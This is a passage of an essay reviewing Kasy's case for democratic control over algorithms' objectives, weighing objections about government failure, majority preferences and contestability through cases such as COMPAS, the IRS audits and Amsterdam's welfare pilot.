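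Kasy acknowledges he has no detailed blueprint for these institutions. Himmelreich's *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) opposes the broader idea of involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that it would duplicate existing institutions, use a lot of resources, and create new injustices and moral oversights. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) replies to sceptics by identifying eight common arguments it considers misconceptions. Sortition at least uses fewer resources, because a panel needs only a small sample of the people affected.

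An algorithm with a good objective would still need audits. Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, a mostly favourable review of Kasy's book, points out that a system trained to predict exam performance may rely on hidden proxies that nobody could guess from its objective. A panel that chose the objective would still want to use fairness measures, such as differences in error rates between groups, to find faults. Kasy also warns that algorithms ignore consequences that nobody can measure, and that this matters more as algorithms get better at maximising what they can measure. Sometimes the right decision may be not to use an algorithm.

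### Real governments and social planners

The strongest objection to public control is that real governments aren't social planners. Philadelphia's probation department seems to have counted only its own costs. The IRS chose a target that led it to audit Black taxpayers more often. US policy on disparate impact has changed with the party in power. A government that controlled every algorithm's objective could do more damage than any one company, since nobody could go elsewhere. Kasy doesn't assume that states are benevolent, and lists the secret police of surveillance states among those who already set AI's objectives. But Autor expects some readers to roll their eyes at an appeal to democracy, given the condition of Western democracies.

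A government that did what its citizens wanted might still choose differently from a social planner. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 315 Mexican residents about who should receive payments like PROGRESA's. Ranking households by the residents' stated preferences would have cut the extra priority for indigenous households from 47% to about 19%, while giving poorer households more priority. The survey was small and took place more than 20 years after the programme began, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a majority can give a minority's gains less weight than a planner who counted everyone equally would. Public control therefore needs legal protection for minorities, which may include the fairness constraints it was supposed to replace.

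The best reply is that people can contest a public body's choices in ways they usually can't contest a company's. Florida's open-records law let reporters measure COMPAS's error rates. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission switched from predicting arrests to predicting convictions after public hearings. A British court ruled against the police for failing to check face recognition for bias, and an elected official in Amsterdam ended the welfare pilot. None of these governments behaved like an ideal planner, but outsiders could expose or change what they did.

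Companies also face outside pressure. Kasy lists strikes, consumer boycotts, bad publicity, lawsuits and regulation. But a company can often refuse changes the law doesn't require, as Upstart did when its monitor recommended a fairer model. Meta accepted numerical targets only after the Justice Department sued it. In the most successful of these challenges, the people affected relied on a government to act for them.

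People can contest a decision without having any control over it. Amsterdam's Participation Council won some changes to the welfare model but couldn't stop the pilot. Kasy criticises this kind of consultation because those in charge can overrule the people they consult. Many people also lack the resources to object or don't know that an algorithm has rated them. A Philadelphia man, for example, learned of his risk rating from a reporter. An agency that keeps its algorithm secret from the people it judges can't claim to be more accountable than a company that does the same.

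Tao raises a newer worry that AI systems producing persuasive text and personalised misinformation may weaken the public debate that democratic control depends on. If so, their builders have power over the people who are supposed to hold them to account, including people who never use the systems.

The ability to contest an algorithm comes mostly from laws on disclosure, hearings and appeals, and legislators could extend these laws to private builders with similar power. They could require a monopoly platform or a government vendor to publish its algorithm's target, the error rates for each group and its reasons for accepting them. Neither would have to publish the full formula, which people could use to manipulate their scores. A small lender with many independent rivals could reasonably be required to report less, because an applicant it wrongly refuses has a good chance of getting a loan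 elsewhere.
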